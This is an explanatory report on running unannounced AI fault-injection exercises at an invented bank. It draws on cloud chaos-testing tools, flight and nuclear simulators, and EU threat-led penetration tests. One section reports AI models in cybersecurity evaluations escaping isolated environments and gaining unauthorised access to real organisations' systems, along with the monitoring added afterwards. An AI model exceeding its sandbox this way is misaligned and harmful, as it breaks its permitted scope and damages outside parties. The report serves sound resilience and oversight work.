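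This arrangement addresses Gaikwad's main concern, that users would receive bad answers, but still breaks the rule against connecting an injection tool to production. That rule guards against a different accident, in which someone mistypes the size of the test group and alters every draft in the queue. The proxy should therefore also cap the number of drafts it alters at the planned number.

A hold can't protect customers from late answers or from a chatbot that replies without a reviewer. It also removes customers' complaints from the exercise.

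### When a boundary turns out to be open

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that safety tests of how well their models can attack computer systems had reached organisations outside the tests. OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of an isolated environment and into another company's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that report prompted the company to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

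A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that supplied the test environment left open an internet connection that both believed was closed, so the models did not have to break through a barrier. Their instructions even said they had no internet access.

Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it first found signs of the problem, but the earliest incident had happened about three months before, in April. None of the affected organisations had raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. The invented bank likewise can't assume that its hold is working just because no customer has complained.

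Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, tell the model exactly what is in scope, and monitor each run as it happens. The company's own monitor blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, then ends the task and alerts a person. This order suits a bank better than alerting someone first, because a wrong reply could reach a customer while that person was reading the alert.

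The models in these evaluations were searching for a way into other systems, whereas the bank's model only drafts replies, so the incidents can't show how often a bank's hold would fail. But the bank's staff could make the same kind of mistake about a boundary. For example, the engineers might believe the hold covers every reply when it covers only email and misses the text messages some customers have asked for. Sending a test draft through each channel just before the exercise would reveal the gap.

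### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules for testing AI on people in real-world conditions, but they probably don't cover the invented bank's exercise. Article 60, in the amended version that EUR-Lex published in July 2026, covers high-risk AI systems that a provider tests before putting them on the market or into service, and the bank's assistant is already in service. Sorting messages and drafting replies also doesn't appear to be a high-risk use under the Act, whose list includes biometrics, education and employment. The list does include assessing people's creditworthiness, so the rules could apply to a bank that injected faults into a new lending model before launching it.

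Articles 60 and 61 apply from 2 August 2026, the general starting date given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The July amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, but that delay applies to parts of the Act's third chapter, and Articles 60 and 61 are in the sixth. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* also gives 2 August 2026 as the date for the amendments that extend real-world testing to more products.

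WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) summarises the conditions for such a test, which the amendments to Article 60 did not change. They include:

- a testing plan that the authorities have approved, or have not answered within 30 days, unless national law provides otherwise
- protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability
- a limit of six months, with one possible extension of another six
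- suitably qualified people to oversee the test
- outputs that people can effectively reverse and disregard

The provider is also liable for any damage during the test and must report serious incidents.

Article 61 requires people to consent freely before they take part in a test, after learning its nature and aims and any inconvenience it may cause, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*. They may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. A bank could ask customers for consent without warning its reviewers, but customers who agree may be more patient than those who refuse, or may write about simpler problems.

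Articles 60 and 61 provide a useful standard for the exercise even if they don't apply. A draft in the hold meets the condition about reversing outputs because the control team can still replace it, but a wrong deadline that has reached a customer's inbox does not.

An exercise that falls outside Article 60 can still be unlawful. WilmerHale points out that the AI Act doesn't affect EU data protection law. The bank also has duties under its contracts and under consumer and banking law, which its lawyers would need to check in each country. A customer who lost money because the bank deliberately gave her the wrong deadline would have good grounds for a complaint, with the log as proof.

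## What can cloud and model providers test for their customers?

The invented bank can block or alter whatever arrives from its model provider, but only the provider can cause failures inside its own systems, such as by switching off a region or serving a faulty version of its model. Google runs both its infrastructure and many of the services that depend on it, so it has long rehearsed failures in both.

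### Google's disaster tests

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, founded the Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) in 2006, according to *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes an annual exercise that lasts several days and involves hundreds of staff. The organisers break live systems. They also bar leaders and experts from taking part to test whether other staff can cope without them.

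A technical team designs the major tests, causes the larger outages and judges the tests that other teams write for their own services. A second team schedules the tests so that they don't conflict. Every test needs a plan for reversing it and a review by people from several technical fields. During the exercise, both teams staff a command centre, where they monitor all the tests and step in when something unexpected happens.

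A service's owners can skip a test they already know it would fail, since causing the outage would teach them nothing, but they can't skip one just because they expect it to pass.

In Google's first disaster exercises, teams tested only their own services and the disaster was theoretical. Later the organisers took down the main servers that manage the company's source code, and found several critical functions that existed in only one place. They then simulated an earthquake near San Francisco by shutting down a data centre. Some teams moved their services to their own workstations, but these fallbacks failed because the organisers had also disconnected the headquarters. The outage also broke the login systems in unexpected ways and locked most teams out of their workstations.

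Many of the problems were in procedures:

- Offices elsewhere had to take over emergency duty, but the setting that redirected alerts to them depended on a system the earthquake had affected.
- The software for approving requests moved to its backup successfully. However, all the critical approvers were cut off at headquarters, and nobody else could change the list of approvers.
- In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 managed it in the next one, when Google learned that the line could hold only 40.
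- A data centre running on generators needed diesel. The staff didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put a six-figure sum on his own credit card.

A fictionalised sidebar to the article shows how such problems can go unnoticed in a discussion. An engineer explains by phone how he would restore a database, and his answer sounds fine. When the organiser asks him to do it, he discovers that a command in the instructions is out of date and that the backup no longer fits in the space set aside for it.

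DiRT has also caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue, although Krishnan doesn't say how much. Google could weigh those losses against the repairs because it bore the losses and owned the systems it repaired. If a model provider broke its service for practice, its customers would bear much of the loss.

### Planned outages of Chubby

Chubby is a Google service that helps programs agree on which of them may use a shared resource. It was so reliable that other teams came to depend on it being available more often than its engineers had promised. The engineers couldn't rewrite the other teams' software, so they held planned outages when Chubby had performed much better than its target. Teams whose services stopped working during an outage learned that they needed a fallback.

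*Why Google Crashes their own Service* illustrates this with a hypothetical target of 99.995% availability, which allows about six and a half minutes of failure in 90 days. If Chubby achieved 99.9999%, it would fail for about eight seconds, leaving more than six minutes for a planned outage.

Customers of hosted language models have less reason for this kind of overconfidence. OpenAI had at least two outages in July 2026, so its customers already know that a model can stop answering. They are more likely to be overconfident that its answers are correct, since they may never notice the wrong ones. But a provider can't reasonably give every customer false information for six minutes as a test, so any exercise with wrong answers needs customers who have agreed to it.

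### What customers can order today

Cloud companies sell tools that let customers break the resources they rent. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, calls its tool Fault Injection Service. In AWS's user guide, an experiment has these main parts:

- An **action** is what the tool does, such as stopping a server.
- A **target** is the set of resources that the action affects. Customers can choose them individually or by a shared property, such as a tag.
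- An **experiment role** gives the tool permission to act on the customer's behalf.
- A **stop condition** is an alarm that ends the experiment when a measurement crosses a threshold.

AWS suggests basing the alarm on the application's steady state, such as its normal response time. The alarm can respond only to what the customer measures, so the invented bank would have to supply its own count of wrong drafts that reached customers. AWS (2024) also added a "safety lever", which stops all experiments in one account and region and prevents new ones until someone releases it. The bank could use it when its model provider reports a real incident.

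In April 2026, AWS's list of fault injection actions included none for Amazon Bedrock or SageMaker, its services for using and running AI models. The general actions for injecting errors into calls to AWS services covered only EC2, which rents out servers, and Kinesis, which carries streams of data. A Bedrock customer therefore can't use these actions to make a model return errors.

Customers can still imitate missing and late answers on their own side of the connection. They can block a private network connection to a service. AWS also lets them delay or drop traffic from some applications to a chosen web address. If the invented bank's gateway ran on Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, AWS's fault injection tool could delay the program by up to 15 minutes or replace its response with an error code.

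It can also let the program finish before reporting an error. The bank could use this to test whether a retry makes its assistant issue the same refund twice.

AWS warns that if anyone changes a private connection's settings while an experiment is blocking it, the blocking action fails and the tool doesn't restore the original settings. In an unannounced exercise, an engineer who finds the blocked connection may change its settings to fix it. The control team therefore needs a record of the original settings and someone who can restore them.

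None of these actions puts a wrong card-dispute deadline into a draft. The Lambda action can set the error code and the type of content, but not the text. AWS does let customers run their own scripts as part of an experiment, so the bank could use one to switch on its own proxy. The bank could then use AWS's alarms and safety lever, but it would have to make sure that stopping the experiment also stopped the proxy.

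AWS (2025) has since added ready-made scenarios for partial failures, including a slowdown within a single availability zone. The company says partial failures are more common than complete outages and can be particularly hard to detect. However, this scenario slows applications without making them produce incorrect results.

Microsoft's equivalent is Azure Chaos Studio. *Proving application resilience on Azure with Chaos Studio* describes "Workspaces", which a customer points at a group of resources. Each workspace uses its own Azure identity to find what the group contains and recommend suitable scenarios. Microsoft based the scenarios on patterns from real Azure incidents, knowledge that customers don't have.

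Customers can also combine actions in sequence or in parallel, as in a Microsoft example that empties a cache while restarting a database and a web application. Microsoft requires explicit permission to inject faults into resources. Some faults need an extra program on a virtual machine, while others act on the resource directly. Continuous faults have a fixed duration, which limits an experiment but, unlike an AWS stop condition, can't end it early when users start to suffer.

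Microsoft's examples involve virtual machines, caches, databases and web applications, but these are only a sample of its fault library. Customers of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models, should check the current list for a model fault before building their own.

### Failures that only the provider can produce

The table separates what the invented bank could imitate by itself from what it could learn only with its provider's help.

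| Failure | What the bank can imitate | What needs the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Regional failover | Sending its own requests to another region | Finding out whether that region copes when everyone moves there |
| Faulty model version | Wrong answers that the bank has designed | Seeing which mistakes the faulty version makes on the bank's messages |
| Shared capacity shortage | Delays and rate-limit errors | Finding out which customers the provider serves first, and how long the shortage lasts |

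Suppose a provider has two regions of equal size, each using 60% of its capacity. If the bank moves its 20,000 daily messages from one to the other, the extra load is negligible and the test succeeds, but it shows only that the bank's requests would reach the second region. If the first region fails, all its customers move at once, and demand on the second rises to 120% of its capacity. At least one request in six then fails or has to wait, and automatic retries add more load.

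Separate regions can also fail together. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, requests to Azure OpenAI intermittently failed or slowed down in several regions for almost seven and a half hours on 29 May 2026. Microsoft traced the problem to high memory use in a service that distributes requests. Customers can easily simulate errors and delays in several regions at once, but they may not think to do so unless they know the regions depend on the same service.

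A provider can test a separate copy of its service without exposing customers to the failures. But the copy won't show how real customers' software reacts. If thousands of applications retry at the same moment, they can prolong a shortage that the provider's own software would have handled.

### Tests that providers schedule with customers

Some companies briefly turn off an old programming interface before retiring it permanently, a practice often called a "brownout". GitHub, which hosts software projects, used brownouts before it stopped accepting account passwords from other software. Customers who had missed the announcements saw their programs fail for a few hours, when there was still time to fix them.

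Model providers could do the same before retiring a model version. But a brownout reveals only what customers are using at the time. The invented bank hasn't sent its second model a request since the spring, so it could miss every brownout and not learn the model was gone until it needed a fallback. Sending the second model a few test messages each day would reveal the problem sooner.

Regulation SCI, a set of US Securities and Exchange Commission rules on the reliability of market technology, makes some joint tests compulsory for exchanges, clearing agencies and certain other market operators. Each operator must designate the members it would need to keep markets fair and orderly in a disaster, and require them to help test its backup systems at least once every 12 months. Operators must also coordinate these tests across the industry.

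A similar exercise for AI could test a shared capacity shortage, because many customers would switch at once and the provider couldn't quietly leave out the difficult ones. But the market tests check access to backup systems, not fluent wrong answers. Participants also know the date, so the tests provide little evidence of how quickly anyone would notice an unannounced failure. A regulator that adopted the idea for AI would have to decide which customers were important enough to include, and the invented bank might not qualify.

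### What would a model provider have to offer?

A provider could start by offering its customers a test endpoint, a separate network address that accepts ordinary requests and produces failures on demand. The provider knows its real error codes, waiting times and streaming formats, so customers wouldn't have to guess them. Test requests would need their own capacity and usage allowance so they don't slow down real ones.

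The endpoint could also offer a faulty version of the model. Anthropic, for instance, knows far more than its customers about its 2025 routing bug and might be able to reproduce it for them. Each answer would carry a label, which the invented bank's gateway would record and remove before reviewers saw the draft. The gateway should decide which replies to hold back by where it sent the request, not by the label, so that a missing label would spoil a measurement but wouldn't release a wrong reply.

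The provider couldn't give the bank a reliable error rate for this version, because the rate depends on the messages, so the bank would still have to compare the faulty and normal models on its own cases. The provider would also have to restrict access, particularly if the fault weakened a safety filter, because people who wanted harmful answers could then request the faulty version.

Finally, the provider would have to give advance notice of any exercise it started, with the time, the maximum size of the fault and a way to stop it immediately. Without notice, the bank might treat the exercise as a real incident and contact customers unnecessarily. The notice could go to the bank's control team alone, since a public announcement would alert the reviewers.

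The contract would need to specify who pays if a wrong answer escapes the exercise. The provider could reasonably accept responsibility for keeping the fault within the agreed limits, and the bank for holding back the replies. Without such an agreement, the provider's safest choice is not to offer tests that inject wrong answers.

Commercial incentives also discourage these tests. A successful exercise may teach the bank how to switch to a competitor, and the provider may lose business if the exercise reveals a weakness in its service. Cloud companies face a milder conflict because AWS and Microsoft charge for each minute a fault runs, and customers who discover a weakness may buy more backup capacity from them.

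The provider's knowledge has gaps too, as Anthropic's 2025 bugs showed. A provider that designs every test will probably leave out the failures it hasn't thought of. The bank therefore needs its own record of what arrived at the gateway and its own people to grade the drafts. It should also choose some of the faults itself or pay an outside tester to do so. For example, the bank knows how much harm a wrong card-dispute deadline would do, but the provider may never include one in its catalogue of faults.

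## What does malfunction training in simulators show?

Airlines and nuclear power stations have trained staff on simulated failures for decades. Their simulators can produce a failure convincingly, but experiments with pilots suggest that practice loses much of its value when trainees know what is coming.

### How an instructor breaks a simulator

A full flight simulator is a replica cockpit on a moving platform, with computer-generated views outside the windows. The instructor sits behind the pilots, chooses a malfunction from a menu, and sets when it starts and how bad it gets. In one experiment, the right engine's thrust began to drop when the aircraft reached 55 knots on take-off, and fell to 40% over 20 seconds. In a fault model, this is a ramp with a known onset and magnitude.

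When the instructor weakens the engine, the simulator calculates that the nose swings to the right and the aircraft climbs more slowly, so the instructor doesn't have to decide what each instrument shows. Nuclear instructors do much the same in a replica control room. When they open a small leak in a simulated cooling pipe, the pressure falls, alarms sound, and the crew follows the procedures it would use at the real plant.

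A fault-injecting proxy, by contrast, inserts only the symptom, so organisers have to add any side effects themselves.

### Why airlines moved the practice out of real aircraft

Airlines used to practise engine failures in the air by throttling back a working engine, and sometimes the exercise was fatal. In March 1967 a Delta Air Lines jet crashed in New Orleans while its crew practised an approach with two of its four engines at idle. The crash killed all six people on board and 13 on the ground. In a simulator, a crew can crash and try again. Instructors can also simulate failures that are too dangerous to cause in flight, such as a spreading fire.

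Airlines also use simulators for line-oriented flight training, in which a crew flies a whole trip and the instructor introduces a problem along the way without stopping to help. The pilots have to notice it, divide up the work and decide whether to land early, while still handling radio calls. Evidence-based training uses data from accidents, incidents and ordinary flights to choose the scenarios, and assesses general skills such as decision-making instead of a fixed list of manoeuvres. For the invented bank, hiding one problem in an ordinary afternoon's drafts would be closer to line-oriented training than giving reviewers a batch of test cases.

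### Checking a nuclear simulator against its plant

American nuclear operators normally take their practical licence test on a "plant-referenced" simulator, which copies the control room of a particular plant. A 1987 rule gave every plant until May 1991 to have a simulation facility, according to *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training, License Examinations* (2022), a staff draft from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

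The current rule, section 55.46 of the federal code on energy (eCFR, *Simulation facilities*), requires the simulator to respond as the plant would to the operators' actions and to normal conditions, disturbances and accidents. If trainees use it to gain the experience they need for a licence, its model of the reactor must match the plant's most recent load of fuel. The owner must test the simulator throughout its life and correct any discrepancies. Before each licensing test, the owner must also let the regulator see the results of any simulator tests with uncorrected failures.

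The NRC (2001) stopped requiring owners to certify their simulators or routinely report failed tests, and relied on continued testing instead. According to the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*, the owner of a new reactor first decides that its simulator qualifies, and the NRC then inspects the simulator.

An industry standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5, specifies what a simulator must do. An undated NRC document, apparently an early version of the standard, lists required malfunctions, starting with the loss of the reactor's cooling water. The simulator had to reproduce large and small breaks, inside and outside the containment. Other malfunctions had to come from a variety of systems, including the electrical supply and the instruments. Where it made sense, the simulator had to let operators recover the plant or limit the damage.

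ANSI's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018), a later edition, sets no criteria for how training programmes use the simulator. A plant could therefore meet the standard while training its operators on the same simulated leak every year.

The NRC is revising the rules. Its *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) would endorse the 2018 edition of the standard. The NRC's *Documents for Comment* lists a further draft of the guide, published in September 2026 as part of a wider proposal, with comments due by 9 November. According to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), that proposal would also allow more flexibility in licensing control-room staff.

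### When pilots know what is coming

Airline regulations require standardised checks, so pilots often know which failures they will face. Casner, Geven and Williams reported in 2013 that airline pilots handled abnormal events well in the form they had practised, but less well when the same events came unexpectedly. The pilots had practised the response much more than recognising when to use it.

Researchers in the Netherlands tested a remedy in 2018. Twenty airline pilots practised flying an unfamiliar light twin-propeller plane after an engine or the rudder had failed. Each flew 14 short runs in about half an hour. Ten of the pilots knew in advance which failure was coming, and they practised each kind several times in a row. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and they learned what each failure was after they had faced it. Their failures alternated, and the timing, the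 side affected and the wind kept changing.

All 20 pilots then flew a circuit at a different airport with a short runway. The right engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. At low speed, the good engine's thrust could overpower the remaining controls, so the pilots had to work out for themselves that they should land fast or with very little power, which neither group had practised.

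Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control completely. If both kinds of practice were equally good, a difference this large would occur about one time in 180.

The unpredictable practice didn't help pilots identify the engine failure faster (both groups took a little over 20 seconds on average), but it improved what they did next. Three pilots from the predictable group reacted to losing control by adding power, which made things worse. If the invented bank measured only detection latency, it could miss this kind of improvement.

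The test took place in the same simulator soon after the practice, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts for months or carries over to a real aircraft. Three of the pilots given unpredictable practice briefly lost control during a practice run, which may have taught them something extra. The difference between the groups was still statistically significant without them.

### What should change from one AI exercise to the next?

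If every exercise at the invented bank puts a wrong card-dispute deadline in the queue on a Tuesday at 10:00, reviewers will learn to check deadlines on Tuesday mornings. The next exercise could begin on a Friday afternoon and give customers the wrong fee, and the one after that could build up over several days.

But variety alone probably isn't enough. The failures the pilots faced differed in timing and direction, but the principle that uneven thrust is most dangerous at low speed applied to all of them. The bank should also choose a lesson to teach, for example that a reviewer who corrects a suspicious fact should report it too, and vary everything else.

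Changing the fault makes progress harder to measure, because one fault may be easier to spot than another. The bank can deal with this by splitting its reviewers into two groups and giving both groups the same two faults in opposite orders. The catch rates in this table are invented.

| Reviewers | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Half A | Wrong deadlines: 60% caught | Wrong fees: 50% caught |
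| Half B | Wrong fees: 40% caught | Wrong deadlines: 70% caught |
| Average | 50% | 60% |

The catch rate improved by ten points for both kinds of mistake. If the whole bank had done deadlines first and fees second, its catch rate would have fallen from 60% to 50%, and the managers might have concluded that the training was making people worse. The bank would need a lot of drafts to be sure of the improvement, because with 200 injected mistakes in each exercise, the 95% margin of error on the change is nearly ten points.

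### Getting the cues right

Even nuclear engineers can't always compare every reading in a simulated emergency with data from the plant. Under NRC guidance on testing simulators, experts should therefore confirm at least that the important readings move in the right direction and that the expected alarms and automatic actions all occur, with no unexpected ones.

The invented bank could apply the same checks before an exercise. Suppose the proxy uses a second model to write the wrong drafts, which adds three seconds to each. The delay might set off a response-time alarm that the real fault would never trigger, and the engineers would start investigating the delay instead of the content. If the bank holds back wrong replies, the opposite problem arises and a signal is missing, because real customers have nothing to complain about. The control team may need to write a few complaints and send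 them through the usual mailbox.

A trial run should include the people who supply such cues. In a letter printed in Nuclear News' *ANS Issues Clarification on ANSI/ANS-3.5-1998* (2002), a simulator supervisor notes that the 1998 edition of the standard required owners to test each scenario, including the instructor's part, before use.

A badly designed simulation can also teach people to do the wrong thing, which trainers call negative training. In November 2001 an American Airlines jet crashed in New York, killing 265 people, after the first officer's rudder movements overloaded the tail fin and it broke off. US investigators named the airline's training as a contributing factor. In one of the airline's simulator exercises, the aircraft briefly stopped responding normally to the controls so that it would roll a long way, and the investigators thought this could have given pilots a false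 idea of how strongly to react.

The bank could make a similar mistake if its control team always restored the normal model after two hours, because engineers would learn that they can wait for the fault to end. It would be better to let the fault continue until somebody switches to the fallback or a safe time limit is reached, and to tell staff afterwards if the time limit ended the exercise. Reviewers could also learn to recognise phrases the second model often uses, which would help them only in exercises.

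### Where the comparison with simulators fails

Flight and nuclear simulators are based on physics. Engineers can calculate how a leak of a given size changes the pressure in a reactor and check the answer against plant data. For a language model, nobody has equations that predict which customers' messages a routing bug will spoil, or how badly, so the bank has to choose those figures itself.

The regulator can consider even simulators of unfinished plants, because owners can test them against plant behaviour predicted from physics. According to the NRC, the owners of new AP1000 reactors at two American sites still had to ask for special approval to hold licence tests on their simulators, which did not yet meet the plant-referenced standard.

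Banks also lack a catalogue of malfunctions. Nuclear engineers know which pipes can break, but a bank can draw only on the incidents that providers have noticed and described. A hosted model may also change at any time, so an exercise that accurately imitated an earlier version may already be out of date. The rule about matching the most recent load of fuel addresses the same problem at a power station, but the station's owner chooses when to refuel.

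The most important difference is that the early nuclear document called for malfunctions with "observable indications on control room instrumentation", whereas a fluent wrong draft may not change any number on the bank's dashboard. The pilots in the Dutch experiment faced a problem closer to this in another test. After take-off, the airspeed indicator began to read too low, and the error grew by one knot every second. Of the 19 pilots with usable results, 18 identified the problem, after about two minutes on average. The two groups didn't differ significantly, so unpredictable practice with engines and rudders gave no clear advantage against a false reading.

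Those pilots expected malfunctions, and they could compare the airspeed with the nose angle, rate of climb and ground speed. A reviewer looking at a wrong deadline may have only memory to compare it with. Practice won't help that reviewer much unless the bank also provides a separate source to check.

Because software can be copied, reviewers can work with the same application and screens they use every day. The bank, unlike a power station, doesn't have to build a replica of their workplace and prove that it is accurate. It only has to prove that the fault is realistic, though for a language model that is the harder part.

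## What does attack testing on live banks show?

Financial regulators already require some banks to let hired testers attack their live systems. In these threat-led penetration tests, the testers imitate real criminals or hostile states, and most of the bank's defenders don't know a test is under way. The tests are a close precedent for an unannounced live exercise at a bank, although the testers look for weak security rather than mistakes by AI models.

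An ordinary penetration test looks for technical flaws, often in a single system. A threat-led test also follows an attack through the bank's people and procedures. For example, testers might trick an employee into revealing her password, use it to reach the payment system, and show that they could have sent money.

### From CBEST to the EU's rules

The UK has run these tests since 2014 under its CBEST programme. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators can request a test as part of normal supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also ask for one. The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018. The ECB wanted to prevent European countries from developing incompatible tests, but left them free not to adopt the framework.

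The EU then made testing compulsory for selected firms through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. Article 26, as reprinted by Springlex (2022), requires tests on live production systems at least every three years, although the authority in charge can change the frequency. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) lists the firms that must test by default, including systemically important banks and payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, but the authority can excuse a firm whose risks don't justify a test. The ECB updated TIBER-EU in early 2025 to match these rules, and banks can now use it as a handbook for meeting them.

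### One test from start to finish

An EU test begins with a letter from the authority. The bank appoints a control team and proposes a scope, which lists the critical functions that testers may attack. The bank's management body must approve the scope. The testers' targets within those functions are called flags.

An outside company then studies who might attack the bank and what those attackers could find out about it. The company proposes several scenarios, and the head of the control team chooses at least three. At most one may be based on a hypothetical future threat.

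The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report their progress at least weekly. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", meaning information or access that lets them continue. For example, if no employee falls for their phishing emails, the control team might give them an ordinary employee's account so that the bank still learns what an intruder could do once inside.

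When the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders about it. Testers and defenders each write a report, then replay the attack together and compare what the testers did with what the defenders saw. They also work together on some weaknesses, including any the testers had no chance to try. The bank then writes a remediation plan that gives the cause of each weakness, the proposed repair, the people responsible and the risk of leaving it unrepaired.

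Finally, the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) stresses that nobody passes or fails, so a bank can receive the same attestation whether or not it stopped the testers.

The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* gives typical times for a British test. The table compares them with the EU's.

| Phase | CBEST, typical | EU rules |
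|---|---|---|
| Scope and hiring | 6 weeks | Up to 6 months to submit the scope |
| Threat intelligence | 10 weeks | Typically 4 weeks |
| Attack | 14 weeks, with planning and review | At least 12 weeks |
| Closure | 4 weeks | Replay within 10 weeks, then a remediation plan within 8 weeks of the authority accepting the reports |

The phases of a British test add up to about eight months, but the average test takes 9 to 12 months. One reason the length varies is the time a firm needs to hire its testers. An EU test that used all the time allowed for paperwork and the shortest permitted attack would take about 60 weeks, plus the time the authority needs for its approvals.

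### Who controls the risk?

The European Commission warns that a test could crash a live system or expose, change or destroy data. Testers may not deliberately interrupt a critical function, make uncontrolled changes to data or touch systems outside the test's scope. They must remove any malicious software they install.

The defenders can do damage too, and the control team has to include that in its risk assessment. At the invented bank, an engineer who suspects that someone has hacked the gateway might shut it down, stopping all 20,000 messages because of a fault in 1% of them. In attack tests, the control team includes people senior enough to hear of any alarm and prevent an overreaction. The invented bank needs someone equally senior, who can stop a worried manager from telling customers that the bank has been attacked.

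Under the EU's rules, the head of the control team may suspend a test in exceptional circumstances that threaten data, property or critical services. The Bank of England lets a British firm's control group order a temporary halt at any time if it has concerns about damage or disruption. For the largest eurozone banks, the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) lets the control team pause a test at any time if the authority's test manager agrees. In an exercise with wrong drafts, reviewers approve one about every minute, so the invented bank's control team should stop the exercise without waiting for agreement and explain its decision afterwards.

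Testers also need legal authority. In the UK, attacking a system without permission could break the Computer Misuse Act, so a test can't go beyond the hiring stage until the firm confirms that the right contracts are in place. For eurozone banks, the ECB wants contracts to forbid acts such as blackmailing or bribing employees. The invented bank's organisers need similar written permission, particularly if they alter messages in a supplier's systems.

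DORA's Article 27, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *Digital operational resilience testing*, requires testers "of the highest suitability and reputability". Under the Commission's regulation, a team from outside the bank normally needs a manager with at least five years' experience of such work, two more testers with at least two years each, five references, and insurance against negligence. The largest eurozone banks may use only outside testers. Other firms can get permission to use their own staff, but must hire outsiders for every third test.

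CBEST also requires testers to tell the regulator if they suspect that a firm has rigged the result, for instance by warning its security staff or leaving weak systems out of the scope. In the eurozone, a bank can lose its attestation if secrecy is breached. An internal AI exercise has no such protection unless the bank creates it, and a manager whose department is being tested would have good reason to tell colleagues the date.

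### What the tests have found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, an annual summary of findings, covers 13 assessments in which testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Many weaknesses were basic. Some staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some help desks did little or nothing to check callers' identities. Poorly tuned alarms at some firms made the early stages of an attack harder to detect.

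The same firms had rated their own use of threat intelligence above target in all four categories. These ratings are consistent with the successful attacks, because a firm can use intelligence well and still have weak defences. But a firm that relied only on self-ratings would not have discovered the weaknesses in its help desk.

The 469 tactics don't measure how good the defenders were, because the Bank of England doesn't say how many tactics failed, how often defenders noticed the successful ones or how long that took. That leaves out detection coverage and latency, the two measures that designers of an AI exercise would most want to borrow. The tested firms also aren't a random sample, since regulators select many of them, sometimes after an incident.

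It is also hard to tell whether the tests make banks safer. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) again reported weaknesses in basic security practices, and similar problems appear in the 2025 summary. The tested firms may not have fixed their weaknesses, or different firms may have had the same ones. Outsiders can't tell which, because the 2025 summary doesn't name the firms. According to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023), regulators had shared the results only with participants until the 2023 summary.

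The same secrecy makes the danger of these tests hard to judge. The 2025 summary doesn't report whether any test interrupted a service or harmed a customer. Firms have good reasons to keep their weaknesses and accidents private, so this omission isn't evidence that accidents are rare.

Critics also object that the tests are infrequent. Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* quotes a commentator who calls them "limited point in time assessments" and recommends combining them with automated checks. The ECB considers a three-year interval normal, partly because the tests cost so much. The objection applies even more strongly to a hosted language model, which its provider may change several times between tests, but a smaller AI exercise could take place much more often.

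### Do the tests cover AI?

British supervisors' recent publications discuss AI mainly as a security threat. The 2025 summary warns that reliance on AI increases firms' exposure to attack, that sophisticated attackers use AI to automate their work, and that AI makes deceptive emails easier to write. The weaknesses it lists do not include wrong answers from a firm's own model. The 2025/26 annual report of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, also mentions recent developments in AI as part of a changing cyber threat.

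The 17 articles of the Commission's regulation don't mention AI, but they don't exclude it either. The scope of a test depends on which functions are critical, not on the kind of software that supports them. A hosted model that helped a bank decide which payments to block could therefore be included. The invented bank's assistant probably wouldn't be, because sorting messages and drafting replies are unlikely to count as critical functions.

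A test can also include the bank's suppliers. Their staff may join the control team or be among the defenders who know nothing about the attack. Several firms that share a supplier can run a "pooled" test, in which at least one scenario must include the supplier's own systems. Banks that depend on the same model provider could in principle run one, but the ECB expects to allow pooled tests of large banks only in exceptional cases, and only if the supplier is willing.

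### What carries over to an AI exercise?

The organisation of an attack test transfers well to exercises that inject AI failures. The table lists a suggested equivalent for each part at the invented bank. These are inferences from the attack tests, and none comes from a regulator.

| Attack test | AI exercise at the invented bank |
|---|---|
| Scope | Senior managers approve which messages the fault may affect |
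| Threat intelligence | Organisers study real model failures and reviewers' past corrections |
| Independent testers | People who don't run the gateway build the fault |
| Leg-up | The control team plants a report if no reviewer sends one |
| Replay | Reviewers and organisers go through the proxy's log together |
| Remediation plan | Each weakness gets a cause, a repair and a named owner |
| Attestation | Internal auditors confirm that the exercise followed its plan |

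Attackers get the leg-up in an attack test, but in the invented bank's exercise the defenders may need one. If nobody reports the wrong drafts, the managers never have to decide whether to switch to the second model, and the exercise can't test that decision. If there is still no report after four hours, the control team could send one that appears to come from a reviewer. The organisers would then record the fault as undetected and time the decision from the planted report.

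The replay may be the most useful part to copy. Suppose the log shows that three reviewers each corrected a wrong deadline hours before anyone reported one. At the replay, all three explain that they thought it was an isolated mistake. The bank would then know to make reporting easier, which it could not have learned from the detection latency alone.

The EU allows ten weeks for the replay, which is far too long because a reviewer at the invented bank would read another 25,000 drafts in that time and forget the one she corrected. The bank should hold the replay the next morning.

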